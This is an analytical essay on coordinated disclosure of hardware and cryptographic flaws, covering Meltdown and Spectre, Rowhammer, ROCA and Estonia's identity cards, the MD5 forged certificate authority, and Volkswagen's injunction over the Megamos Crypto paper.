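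The mitigation for Meltdown is a change to the operating system that hides most kernel memory from ordinary programs. Spectre originally had two variants. For the first, developers have to change web browsers and the compilers that turn source code into programs. The second needs changes to the operating system and new microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that its maker can update. These measures don't repair the circuits, and Art Manion of CERT/CC told a US Senate committee in July 2018 that fully resolving most of the flaws would require newly designed processors (Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*).

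Hiding kernel memory slows every switch between a program and the kernel, so the slowdown depends on what the computer does. Schneier wrote in *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors* that the Meltdown update could reduce performance by almost a third. Google reported minimal impact in its cloud, and Microsoft told Fortune (2018) that most of its cloud customers should notice nothing. Both companies wanted to reassure customers, but all three statements can be true. According to Manion, an individual user might not notice the change, while the owner of busy servers might have to buy more of them.

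### Who knew during the 2017–2018 embargo

Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. His email said, about a third of the way down, that Project Zero had told nobody else, not even the rest of Google, and that the chip makers should tell whoever needed to know. The companies missed that passage and assumed Google already knew, so Google's incident response team heard 45 days late, as one of its engineers explained in SearchSecurity's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018).

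Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have fallen on 30 August. The team granted an extension on 7 August and, after consulting the companies, later set the disclosure date as 9 January 2018. Intel (2018) told Congress that a core group first developed the mitigations, and that Intel then briefed certain computer makers and cloud providers so they could test and install them. These customers had to keep the information confidential until the January date.

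| Who learned of the flaws | When | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June 2017 | 216 |
| Google's incident response team | Mid-July | About 170 |
| Some Linux kernel developers, as a rumour | 25 October | 70 |
| Computer makers, about one Spectre variant | 29 November | 35 |
| FreeBSD's security team | Late December | Under 14 |
| US-CERT and CERT/CC | 3 January 2018 | 0 |

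The November date comes from a confidential Intel memo described in SearchSecurity's *Intel Spectre vulnerability memo raises questions of OEM disclosures*. US-CERT was the US government's computer emergency team.

The secret did not last until 9 January. Linux is open source, so its developers had to add the Meltdown defence in public. Researchers at Graz University of Technology noticed that people who normally justify their changes were pushing this one through without a full explanation. One of the researchers told the Daily Herald that the only reason they could think of was a much bigger attack that companies were rushing to stop in secret. An observer quoted by Willison (2018) thought the change looked like a security patch with a deadline. Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government* reports that The Register, a technology news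 site, broke the story on 2 January. The companies published the next day.

The Graz team, Paul Kocher and Anders Fogh also share the credit for finding the flaws. Researchers had discussed the underlying problem as early as 1995, yet several developed working attacks within about a year of each other. Rediscovery can therefore be rare for decades and then happen several times in quick succession, which a constant yearly rate does not capture. An embargo adds to the risk of rediscovery when the defence being prepared gives outsiders a clue to the flaw.

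### Complaints from those left out

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable Linux kernel, said that Intel had briefed the Linux companies SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical separately and forbidden them to talk to one another. Each developed its own solution. Intel let them cooperate only in the last week of December, and it never included Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux that he described as one of the most widely used (Kerner (2018), in *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown, Spectre Response*).

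FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, got a confidential briefing too late to have its updates ready. In *Response to Meltdown and Spectre*, Tetlow (2018) told FreeBSD users on 8 January that the short notice had delayed the fixes. Joyent, a small cloud company owned by Samsung, got no notice. Its chief technology officer, Bryan Cantrill, complained that "other folks had a six-month head start," a remark repeated in The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018).

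This last complaint is the most serious. Cloud services faced the greatest danger, because strangers rent space on the same machine and one customer could read another's data. The largest services had used the embargo to prepare. Google started installing mitigations in September, according to Reuters, and Amazon said when the news broke that all but a single-digit percentage of its main cloud service already had protection. Joyent's customers faced the same kind of risk without any of that preparation. Intel had chosen its partners largely by how well they could help with the work, which favours large companies, rather than by how much danger their customers faced.

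The US government also learned of the flaws from the news, later than several Chinese technology companies that were Intel customers. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reported that none of the seven companies Congress questioned had told US-CERT or CERT/CC in advance. Intel said it had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. It also argued that warning critical infrastructure operators earlier would not have produced mitigations any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. Intel judged the danger to industrial control computers to be low because most of them cannot run a stranger's code.

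Intel was right that a power company could not have written microcode. But operators also have to test updates, and many of the first ones were faulty. One Windows update for Meltdown let any program read and change kernel memory, which was worse than the original flaw. Others stopped some AMD computers from starting. Intel gave its microcode to partners on 24 December and withdrew it for two families of processors less than five weeks later, in January, because it made them restart unexpectedly. The heads of the two congressional committees wrote that notifying companies late can greatly increase the risk when they have extensive testing to do, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018).

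### The advice to replace the processor

CERT/CC had to write its notice on these flaws from scratch once they became public. In the first version, it told owners to replace the processor, because "fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware". A day later it deleted that recommendation and told people to install updates instead. An Intel spokeswoman told VentureBeat (2018) about the change and said that CERT/CC had corrected some inaccuracies.

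The original sentence described the flaw fairly but was useless as advice because, as Schneier pointed out, owners could not buy a processor without the flaw. CERT/CC's explanation for deleting the sentence was less accurate than the sentence itself. CERT/CC blamed a complex interaction between hardware and operating systems, although Manion later told the Senate that the flaws were intrinsic to the hardware. The current notice is better. It describes replacing installed processors as impractical, but advises organisations to consider the flaws and the cost of the mitigations when they buy new systems.

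A few days' notice would probably have prevented the mistake by giving CERT/CC time to ask the chip makers whether unaffected processors existed before advising people to buy one.

Manion thought the embargo process "reasonably successful" but too focused on preventing leaks, which seems right. The embargo protected a large share of the world's cloud customers before attackers had the details. Intel also knew of no attacks during those months, although this is weak evidence because reading memory through the cache leaves little trace in ordinary logs. The worst failures came from leaving people out or keeping them from working together, and the companies could have avoided several of these failures without publishing any earlier.

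### Rowhammer and the defences that failed

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes every row many times a second. Repeatedly opening one row makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before the next refresh, its bit flips. An attacker can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change data that their program has no permission to access.

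In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel Labs tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and flipped bits in 110 of them, including all the tested modules made in 2012 and 2013. Many people could still regard the flips as a reliability problem. In March 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google published two exploits. One broke out of the sandbox in which the Chrome browser ran certain programs, and the other took over a Linux computer by flipping bits in the tables that control which memory each program can use. They suggested that memory makers had known of the effect for some time and that earlier publicity might have exposed the security problem sooner.

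Computer makers first responded by refreshing memory more often, which slows the computer and uses more power. Later chips had a built-in defence called target row refresh, which detects rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours. But the chip can track only a few rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes how an attack called TRRespass overwhelmed this tracking by using many rows at once. In 2020 it worked on roughly a third of the tested modules of DDR4, then the standard memory. The next year a team at ETH Zurich used irregular access patterns to flip bits in all 40 modules it tried.

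Modules that had resisted the first attack were therefore not safe, and the same has been true of processors. *ZENHAMMER* (Jattke, Wipfli and colleagues, 2024) extended Rowhammer to AMD's Zen processors, which had escaped earlier attacks mainly because researchers did not know how these processors arranged data in memory. Established methods also became much less effective on recent Intel processors, until *ρHammer* (2025) revived them with a different kind of memory request.

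Memory makers kept the details of target row refresh secret, which delayed outside researchers but did not stop them. The secrecy also hampered other defenders. A processor maker or cloud company that wants to refresh the neighbours of a frequently accessed row must know which rows are physically adjacent, and memory makers do not normally publish that.

DDR5, the current standard, has not solved the problem either. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published an attack called Phoenix that worked on all 15 DDR5 modules they tested, all made by SK Hynix. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack but slowed their benchmark by 8.4%. *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security site on 29 October 2026, reported that AMD had slowed DDR5 memory to protect against Rowhammer.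 Ordinary users had noticed the loss of speed, though nobody had reported a real attack. Objecting to the slowdown is understandable, but victims might not report an attack because a bit flipped by an attacker looks like an ordinary memory fault. A home computer that runs few strangers' programs needs the defence less than a shared server does.

Graphics processors, which companies also rent out for AI work, went through the same cycle faster. *GPUHammer* showed in July 2025 that Rowhammer works on the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card. NVIDIA recommended error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair small errors. Amir (2026) wrote in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that NVIDIA had been giving this advice for a year when *GPUThor* (2026) showed how to defeat ECC. The attacker only needs to be able to run a program on the card. On an RTX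 A6000, the attack gave full control of the host computer, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). Customers who had relied on ECC were in much the same position as the TETRA owners who had installed a patch that did not work.

The newest designs count how often a program opens each row, so an attacker can no longer overflow a short list. Owners can get this only by buying new memory and a processor that supports it. An embargo on a Rowhammer attack can give cloud companies time to change refresh settings or separate their customers, but most of the world's memory will still be unrepaired when it ends. This is a reason for a shorter embargo than the one for Meltdown, where an ordinary software update could protect most machines. The Phoenix team waited about three months before publishing.

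### AMD's unsupported processors in August 2026

Some processor flaws become public after the maker has stopped issuing updates. In August 2026 the security researcher Christopher Domas published a method and working code for bypassing memory protection on AMD processors from the first half of the 2010s. He called the project Skitter Creek Bath Salts.

These computers reserve parts of memory for a separate security processor and for low-level firmware, and hide them even from the operating system. The main processor checks whether a program may use an address, then passes the request to the memory controller, which finds the physical cell for that address. Domas found that software can change which cell an address refers to while the computer is running, so an address that passes the check may lead to a cell in a reserved area.

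In *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026), a bulletin dated 6 August, AMD thanks Domas, by an online alias, for taking part in coordinated disclosure. AMD said that the affected processors (Families 15h and 16h) no longer receive security updates, and that an attacker would already need administrator rights. It offered no mitigation and did not advise owners to replace anything. It did not make clear whether it was unable or unwilling to act. If nobody can lock the relevant settings, as the bulletin suggests, a firmware update might not have helped even while the processors had support.

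InfoQ's *DRAM Controller Register Manipulation Breaks CPU Memory Isolation* (2026) states that the method gives unprivileged software access to protected memory, but later says it requires control of the kernel. AMD also says kernel control is required. On a personal computer, an attacker with that much control can already read almost everything the owner cares about. The flaw matters more where a cloud company rents out a whole machine, because the customer legitimately has administrator rights and could tamper with firmware that the next customer will rely on. Few companies are likely to rent out processors this old.

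So publishing the code probably did little harm, far less than publishing an exploit for a router that strangers can reach over the internet. It also lets other researchers check related chips. Antipov (2026) noted in *Используете ПК на процессоре AMD?* that Domas developed the method on Family 16h partly because AMD still published detailed documentation for its memory controller. AMD left those details out from the next family onwards, including for the Zen processors in current computers, and nobody has shown that the method works on them.

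If newer AMD products shared the design, AMD would still have customers to protect and perhaps some way to protect them, and the released code would help attackers begin developing attacks on those products. A finder who plans to publish code for an old processor should therefore first ask the maker, in writing, whether newer products share the design, and test one if possible.

### Deciding whom to include, for how long, and what to do after a leak

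Chip makers cannot secretly bring other companies together to work on every flaw. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD covered more than 200 vulnerabilities in one round of advisories in November 2026, and that fixes for some were still pending or unavailable. A long embargo makes sense only for the few flaws that require several companies to build defences together.

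Manion told the Senate that the companies that can change the faulty component should be told first, followed by those whose products depend on it, such as operating-system makers. In rare cases, major cloud providers and the operators of critical infrastructure should also be told. An organisation whose policy is to publish quickly can be told shortly before disclosure. Manion could recall only a few leaks from CERT/CC's wider sharing in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, and none by the US government's own response teams.

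That record weakens the case for leaving coordinators out, although few of those cases would have interested journalists as much as Meltdown. Manion acknowledged that governments are a harder problem, since they may be both customers and regulators of the same company. Among government agencies, a chip maker could give early notice only to those it trusts to use the information solely for defence, and could send them instructions for protecting machines rather than an exploit.

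The finder should ask the maker for a list of who has been told and who is responsible for telling the rest. Google's 45-day gap came from one overlooked sentence. The people on the list also need permission to talk to one another. Intel had learned this by August 2018, when it properly involved Linux developers before Foreshadow, a related flaw, was published. Since 2019 the Linux kernel project has had a written procedure for undisclosed hardware flaws, with encrypted mailing lists where developers from rival companies can work on a single solution.

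The length of the embargo should depend on when tested defences can reach the most exposed machines. In a more recent case, MIT researchers found a weakness in Safe RET, a Linux mitigation for Spectre-like attacks on AMD processors. They reported it to AMD and Intel on 5 February 2026, according to The Hacker News, and AMD published *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) six months later, on 6 August. AMD traced the problem to the Linux code, and a kernel update has since fixed it. Six months is long for a software flaw, which is a reason to review the embargo's end date as soon as the cause is clear. If the flaw is in the silicon, waiting for the next generation of chips would leave current owners without a warning for years.

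Manion thought a flaw as big as Meltdown was unlikely to stay secret through a long embargo, and public clues appeared from November 2017. The participants should therefore agree at the start what will end the embargo early, such as an outsider describing the flaw or a news report naming it. They should also avoid adding a revealing change to public code until the other defences are nearly ready. They should notify governments and smaller companies well before the planned date. Under one programme, Microsoft told governments about flaws five days before publication, but Meltdown came out six days early, before that notice was due.

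In the first weeks, the group should prepare a notice for owners that lists the affected products, the available mitigations and a contact for companies that have not been told about the flaw. The group can then publish it within hours if the flaw leaks. Deciding whether to release an unfinished update is harder, because a rushed update can stop a computer from starting. Cloud companies that run different customers' programs on the same machine may have to install an update after brief testing, or move customers onto separate machines until it is ready. A hospital or factory whose computers run only known software can test for longer, and the group should include this in the notice.

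## Withholding details of broken keys, certificates and cards

Patching a program that generates bad cryptographic keys protects only the keys it generates afterwards. Each key pair has a public key, which the owner hands out, and a private key, which the owner uses to sign documents, prove their identity or decrypt messages. If somebody can work out the private key, no software update will make that pair safe again. The owner needs a new pair, and everyone who trusted the old one has to stop trusting it, which is called revocation. Until they do, an attacker can pose as the owner.

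Replacing broken keys, certificates or cards can depend on thousands or millions of people. Finders have often tried to publish enough to get the keys replaced while holding back what an attacker would need. In the disputes over the MIFARE Classic travel card and the Megamos Crypto car-key chip, companies wanted courts to suppress the method itself. Usually the finder decides what to withhold, and has to judge how quickly others could work it out.

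### Keys that anyone could recompute

In 2006 a maintainer of the Linux distribution Debian removed some lines from its copy of OpenSSL, a widely used program for generating keys. After the change, the only randomness left came from the number Linux assigns to each running program, which at the time went no higher than 32,768. For any given type and length of key on a given kind of processor, an affected machine could produce only about that many different keys.

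Debian announced the flaw on 13 May 2008 with a patch and a tool for finding weak keys. It had nothing useful to withhold, because the faulty code was public and anyone could run it 32,768 times to generate the weak keys. Within days H D Moore, who founded the Metasploit collection of exploits, published complete sets of the keys, including the private halves. A complete list also helped defenders, since a server could use it to refuse every weak key, including those that people had copied to other systems.

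Owners were slow to replace the keys. Scott Yilek, Eric Rescorla and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day, beginning four days after the announcement, and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months later, 30% of those servers were still vulnerable. Some of the companies that vouch for websites' keys also kept approving weak ones.

A flaw in RSA keys that two teams reported in February 2012 was nearly as hard to hide. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. Finding the primes from N alone is extremely slow if they are large. But many routers and firewalls generated their keys just after first starting up, before they had gathered enough randomness, so two devices could get the same p and a different q. The greatest common divisor of their two values of N is then p, and a computer can find it almost instantly with a method known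 since Euclid. In one computation that year, researchers compared 11,170,883 keys and broke 16,717 of them in an hour and a half, using about $5 of rented computing.

Anyone who knew that devices shared primes could break the affected keys with a textbook method. Nadia Heninger's team withheld the names of the affected products while it contacted dozens of makers, and set up a website where owners could check a key. In 2016 Marcella Hastings, Joshua Fried and Heninger measured how makers and owners had responded. They collected 81 million distinct keys from scans made between 2010 and 2016 and broke more than 313,000 of them. Several makers had issued advisories, and Linux developers had repaired one cause of the problem, but many makers had apparently never released a patch, few owners had installed the patches that existed, and some products had become vulnerable since 2012. Withholding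 the names may have delayed attackers slightly, but makers and owners made little use of that time to fix the problem.

### The forged certificate authority of 2008

A browser trusts a website because a company called a certificate authority has signed a certificate linking the site's name to its public key. The authority signs a hash, a short fingerprint of the certificate, so two certificates with the same hash can share one signature. In 2004, researchers showed that they could make two different files with the same hash under MD5, a hash function from 1991. By 2007, they had a method flexible enough to threaten certificates in theory. Six authorities were still issuing certificates with MD5 in 2008.

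In *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) describe buying an ordinary website certificate from RapidSSL, a certificate authority, and copying its signature onto a second certificate that they had built to have the same MD5 hash. The second certificate made them an authority that all the common browsers trusted. They could have impersonated any bank or shop, whether or not its own certificate used MD5. They succeeded on the fourth attempt, after spending $657 on certificates and using about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles for the computation.

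The team demonstrated the forged authority live in Berlin on 30 December 2008. It kept the private key secret and had backdated the certificate to August 2004 so that any computer with a correct clock would reject it as expired. It also warned browser makers in advance, because the certificate had no room for the address a browser would need to check for revocation. The team withheld its code and its improvements to the 2007 method. Its slides, *MD5 Considered Harmful Today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues), argued that carrying out a theoretical attack is sometimes the only way to bring about change.

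RapidSSL's owner, Verisign, stopped using MD5 for those certificates as soon as the work became public. RapidSSL had kept using MD5 through four years of papers about its weaknesses, much as GSM operators had kept A5/1. Website owners did not have to replace their certificates, because an attacker needed a new signature from an authority that still used MD5. A few companies could therefore stop the attack, which made a short period of secrecy worthwhile. The team estimated that experienced researchers would need at least a month to repeat its work. It published the method after 71 days and the code after 168, when it believed the major authorities had stopped using MD5.

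They had, but Microsoft still used MD5 in a licensing service for one of its server products. In May 2012 security researchers announced the discovery of Flame, espionage malware that had mostly infected computers in the Middle East. It could spread by posing as a Windows update, using a Microsoft signature that its makers had forged through that service. CWI (2012), the Dutch research institute where Marc Stevens of the Berlin team worked, dated the forgery to February 2010, eight months after the team released its code.

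Flame's makers had apparently gained nothing from the released code, although the dates make the release look like a mistake. Stevens found that they had used a different version of the attack, which they may have been developing before the code came out. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, estimate that this version needed about 2^49.3 MD5 computations, roughly 27 times as many as the published method's 2^44.55. Keeping the code secret for longer would therefore probably not have stopped Flame's makers.

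Stevens acknowledged that any other knowledgeable attacker could have used the published code against the same Microsoft service. The team had checked the website certificates that browsers see, but nobody outside Microsoft could easily have checked its licensing system. Before releasing code, a finder should therefore ask large software makers to search their own products for the broken algorithm and confirm in writing that they have stopped using it.

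### ROCA and the test tool that gave away the method

In January 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner organisations discovered a pattern in RSA keys from chips made by the German company Infineon and used in identity cards, laptops and security tokens. The pattern allowed an attacker to compute a private key from the public key alone. *Public disclosure*, the announcement from CRoCS, the university's cryptography laboratory, put the cost at $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. The researchers told Infineon at the start of February and agreed to an eight-month embargo. The flaw became known as ROCA, after the title of their paper.

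On 16 October they announced the flaw and released programs that test whether a key has it. They withheld the attack for about two more weeks, until a conference. Owners badly needed the test because other companies had built the chips into their own products, and buyers could not tell from the label which products contained them. But the programs had to contain the pattern that identifies a weak key.

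In *Reconstructing ROCA*, Bernstein and Lange (2017) explain what they learned from the source code of the finders' key-testing tool. Dividing a normal RSA key by 11 can leave any of ten remainders, but dividing an Infineon key by 11 leaves only 1 or 10. Dividing an Infineon key by 37 leaves one of only three remainders instead of 36. Bernstein and Lange guessed that the secret primes had the same restriction, which would narrow the search enough for a published factoring technique to work. The title of the finders' forthcoming paper named that technique. The pair had the main ideas within a day and, working part-time, had attack software within a week that ran 5 to 25% faster than the finders' announced speed.

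Bernstein and Lange sent their results privately to the finders and published them on 5 November, after the paper was out. Before then, they posted hashes of their notes on Twitter. A hash commits its author to a document without revealing it, so Bernstein and Lange could later prove what they had known and when. This is a good way for a finder to claim a discovery during an embargo, although it gives owners no information they can act on.

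Both are leading cryptographers, and few other people could have matched that week's work. They argued, however, that an attacker could have started much earlier, because a 2016 paper had already shown that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random. Their best guess was that serious attackers had been exploiting the flaw for years. They offered no direct evidence, but conditions favoured attackers because outsiders had apparently never reviewed how the chips chose primes, and the certification process awarded extra points to designs that attackers would find hard to obtain.

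### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to sign contracts, deal with the government and vote online. The Estonian government learned of the flaw from the researchers on 30 August 2017, almost seven months after Infineon did. Valtna-Dvořák (2020), in *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification*, analysed interviews with 41 Estonian experts to find out why. The European Union's notification rules were designed for incidents that had already done harm. Austria had sent other member states a notice, but it was too general for Estonian officials to recognise their own problem. Interviewees said that Infineon's representative had denied any connection in June, and alleged that large customers such as Google had been replacing their cards since May.

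Gemalto, which supplied the cards, confirmed the weakness on 5 September, a day after the Estonian police asked about it, according to ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*. Although the embargo lasted eight months, the most exposed government had less than seven weeks' notice before the public announcement. As with Meltdown, the finders could not rely on the maker to pass on the warning.

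Estonia warned the public that same week that almost 750,000 cards had a security risk, without explaining how an attack would work. It also closed its public database of keys, as The Register reported in *Kurat võtku! Estonia identifies security risk in almost 750,000 ID cards* (2017). This was a sensible mitigation because the attack starts from a public key, but it could not protect everyone. Anyone who had received a signed document probably already had the signer's public key.

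The government was able to keep most of the plastic cards in use. Their chips also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, a different way of making key pairs that the flaw did not affect, and holders could switch to it over the internet with a card reader. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by the Estonian company Cybernetica, says that engineers settled on this plan quickly and spent most of their time building and testing the software and adapting other organisations' services. Updates began on 31 October, with technical problems. Some of the interviewed experts complained that the renewal system had gone live without testing. The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) had said in October that it was testing the software and handing out test cards, so the experts may have meant that nobody had tried the system at full scale.

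By then the ROCA test tool had been public for 15 days. After the researchers published their summary, a police official saw no reason to suspend any cards, according to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. At midnight on 3 November, with the full paper out, the government suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards over identity-theft risk* (2017) reported that Prime Minister Jüri Ratas said the threat had become real. It was already real in October for an expert attacker, because the test tool revealed most of the method.

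Attacking a card cost $20,000 or more, which limited the danger during those 18 days. A criminal might have impersonated a few wealthy people but could hardly have forged enough votes to swing an election. Officials had relied on a higher estimate of €80,000 per card, or €60 billion for all of them, which Bernstein and Lange thought thousands of times too high. Estonia nevertheless knew of no abuse.

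A month after the suspension, RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) counted about 330,000 updated cards. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) put the number at 494,000 by the end of March 2018, or 95% of the cards used electronically. The government then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards, most of which nobody had used online for a year. This went far better than Debian's key replacement. Renewal was easy, and the government could disable every old key at once, so even people who did nothing were safe from impersonation. Because Estonian signatures carry a time stamp, documents signed before the flaw became known stayed valid.

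RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) estimated that the flaw affected at least a billion chips worldwide and noted that other countries had revoked certificates outright. Spain also suspended its identity cards that November. Estonia's former president, Toomas Ilves, complained in IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* that other countries and organisations were staying silent about the flaw.

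### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A large enough quantum computer would break both Estonia's new elliptic-curve keys and RSA keys. No such machine exists yet, but anyone planning to replace keys needs to know how large it would have to be. In March 2026 Google's quantum team estimated that about 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer, would be enough to break a common type of elliptic-curve key. The team withheld its circuits, the detailed instructions for the attack, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify the claim without seeing the circuits (Google Research, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*).

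This seemed a good arrangement for defenders, who need to know what resources the attack requires but not how to carry it out. Withholding the details reminded computer scientist Scott Aaronson of two physicists who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a chain reaction required and did not publish the answer (Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*). The comparison is loose, because Google published its answer and withheld only the method behind it.

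The first problem was in the proof software. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's code to forge a proof that it had a much better circuit than Google's. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stood. But readers who cannot see the circuits have to trust the proof software, which in this case had accepted a false claim.

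The secrecy lasted about two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published his own circuits in full. PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) compares the two most compact designs. Schrottenloher's needed more qubits than Google's (1,192 against 1,175) but about 11% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations in the central step of the attack. He had found the main technique in an earlier Google paper about a different problem.

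Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, had not expected the secret to last the year. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that announcing a solution while hiding it draws people to the problem, since they now know that an answer exists. Criminals also learn whom to threaten for the details. He concluded that researchers should publish such work. He is probably right about circuits that nobody can run yet. For an attack that works today, two months of secrecy could give a card issuer enough time to replace its keys.

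### RSA-896 and the time that secrecy still buys

RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a public factoring contest. MathWorld (2003) listed it as unsolved, with a $75,000 prize. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored it on 19 September 2026 with the help of the AI model Claude. Sixteen days earlier, Eric Lu of the company Cognition had used its Devin agent to factor an 862-bit number, breaking the 829-bit record set in 2020. According to PostQuantum's September report, the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

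Weis warned that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors. Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much computation as factoring an 896-bit one, by the standard formula for the fastest known method. Factoring threatens even properly generated keys, and there are no details to withhold because the method has been public for decades. The owner of an old card or device that cannot use longer keys will have to replace it.

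These records do not show how quickly an AI agent could reconstruct a withheld attack. They do show agents doing the adapting and speeding up of code that made the MD5 attack slow to copy. The month that the MD5 team expected skilled imitators to need is therefore a poor guide today. The earlier cases give a rough idea of what each technique offered before such help was common:

| What the finders or government released | How it helped defenders | How long the withheld part lasted |
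|---|---|---|
| A warning that the flaw existed (Estonia, 2017) | The government could prepare holders and hide public keys | About six weeks, until the test tool came out |
| A test tool (ROCA, 2017) | Owners could identify weak keys in any product | Bernstein and Lange had the main ideas in a day and an attack within a week |
| A live demonstration (MD5, 2008) | Authorities had proof that they must stop using MD5 | The team published the method itself after 71 days |
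| A zero-knowledge proof (Google, 2026) | Organisations could plan replacements around a cost estimate | Schrottenloher matched it in about two months |

A bare warning reveals the least, but owners cannot use it to identify weak keys. A demonstration gives stronger evidence and can still leave out the method, so it suits cases where a few companies can stop the attack. If the withheld part is mostly programming and the idea is already in print, a finder should now plan for it to stay secret for only days, even if recreating it would once have taken a team a month.

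The finder should treat releasing a test tool as releasing the attack. Issuers usually have a list of the public keys they issued, so the finder can give them the tool privately, and they can find the weak keys and prepare replacements before the public learns the pattern. In Estonia's case, private testing would have let the government suspend the cards before the tool became public. Owners of products with no central issuer could send their public keys to a testing website that keeps its code private. The ROCA researchers offered such a service but also released the code. Even if the code stays private, an attacker could learn the pattern by submitting many specially chosen numbers to the website, and the operator would build up a list of weak keys that a thief would want.

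## Responding when the maker goes to court: Volkswagen and Megamos Crypto

A maker that disagrees with a finder about what to withhold can ask a court to decide. Volkswagen did this in June 2013, and an English injunction then stopped three academics for two years from publishing their full analysis of a car-key chip. In 2008 a Dutch court had refused a similar request from the maker of a travel-card chip that two of the same researchers had studied.

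### What the researchers found

An immobiliser stops a thief from starting a car without its key. A chip in the key, called a transponder, stores the same secret number as the car. When the driver switches on the ignition, the car and the transponder exchange radio messages to prove that each has the number. If the transponder gives the wrong answer, the car cuts off the fuel and the spark. This system is separate from the remote control that unlocks the doors. An EU directive of 1995 made immobilisers compulsory in new cars, and researchers credit their widespread use with cutting car theft by about 40%. In a car with a start button, the immobiliser may be the only defence against a thief who has got inside.

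The Swiss company EM Microelectronic makes the Megamos Crypto immobiliser transponder, which uses a secret cipher developed by the French defence group Thales. Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo put it in many of their models. Verdult, Garcia and Ege chose to study immobilisers after police told them about unexplained car thefts (*Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, 2015). The police suspected that thieves were using car diagnostic devices. Researchers had already broken the other three widely used immobiliser transponders.

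The team found three ways to recover the secret number, each relying on a different weakness:

| Weakness | What an attacker needed | Who could reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cipher's internal state was 56 bits, much smaller than the 96-bit key | Two recorded exchanges and up to two days on a specialised computer | Nobody, without a new cipher |
| Many transponders had unlocked memory or a publicly known PIN | About 30 minutes of radio contact | Carmakers, or owners with the right equipment |
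| Some carmakers chose predictable keys | Two recorded exchanges, a large precomputed table and a few minutes on a laptop | Carmakers, by choosing random keys |

The researchers used the second attack to start several cars. All three attacks require access to both the car and its key, which a parking attendant or a rental customer could easily have.

A software update could not repair the cipher, because the cipher was part of the transponder's design and had to match the one in the car. Replacing it would have meant new keys and a change to every car. Tim Watson of the University of Warwick called the flaw serious and hard to correct quickly, according to Cyber Defense Magazine's *Cyber Warnings*. The researchers estimated that a better chip would have cost at most a dollar more.

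### How Volkswagen stopped the paper

To get the cipher for analysis, the researchers bought Tango Programmer, a €1,000 product that locksmiths use to make car keys, from a Bulgarian company called Scorpio-LK. The product's software, which had reportedly been available online since 2009, contained the cipher in compiled form, and the researchers worked backwards from that to a full description. A laboratory could also have recovered the cipher by cutting open a chip and tracing its circuits, for about €50,000.

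The researchers told EM Microelectronic about the vulnerability in November 2012 and planned to present their paper at the USENIX Security conference the following August. Volkswagen did not learn of the paper until 23 May 2013. It asked them to leave out the cipher, and when they refused, it went to the High Court in London. On 25 June Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, a temporary order meant to last until a trial (*Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia*, 2013 EWHC 1832 (Ch)).

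Volkswagen sued for breach of confidence. In English law, a person can have a duty to protect a secret they never promised to keep, if they should have realised that it was confidential. The judge added Thales to the case because the secret probably belonged to Thales, but he accepted that Volkswagen also had a legitimate interest in it.

In 1999 Mr Justice Jacob ruled, in a case about coin-checking machines, that someone who buys a product may reverse-engineer it, even to extract encrypted information. Both sides in the Volkswagen case argued on the basis that this was correct, so the dispute was over how Scorpio-LK had obtained the cipher. The researchers had a good defence if Scorpio-LK had cut open a chip, but not if it had used stolen documents.

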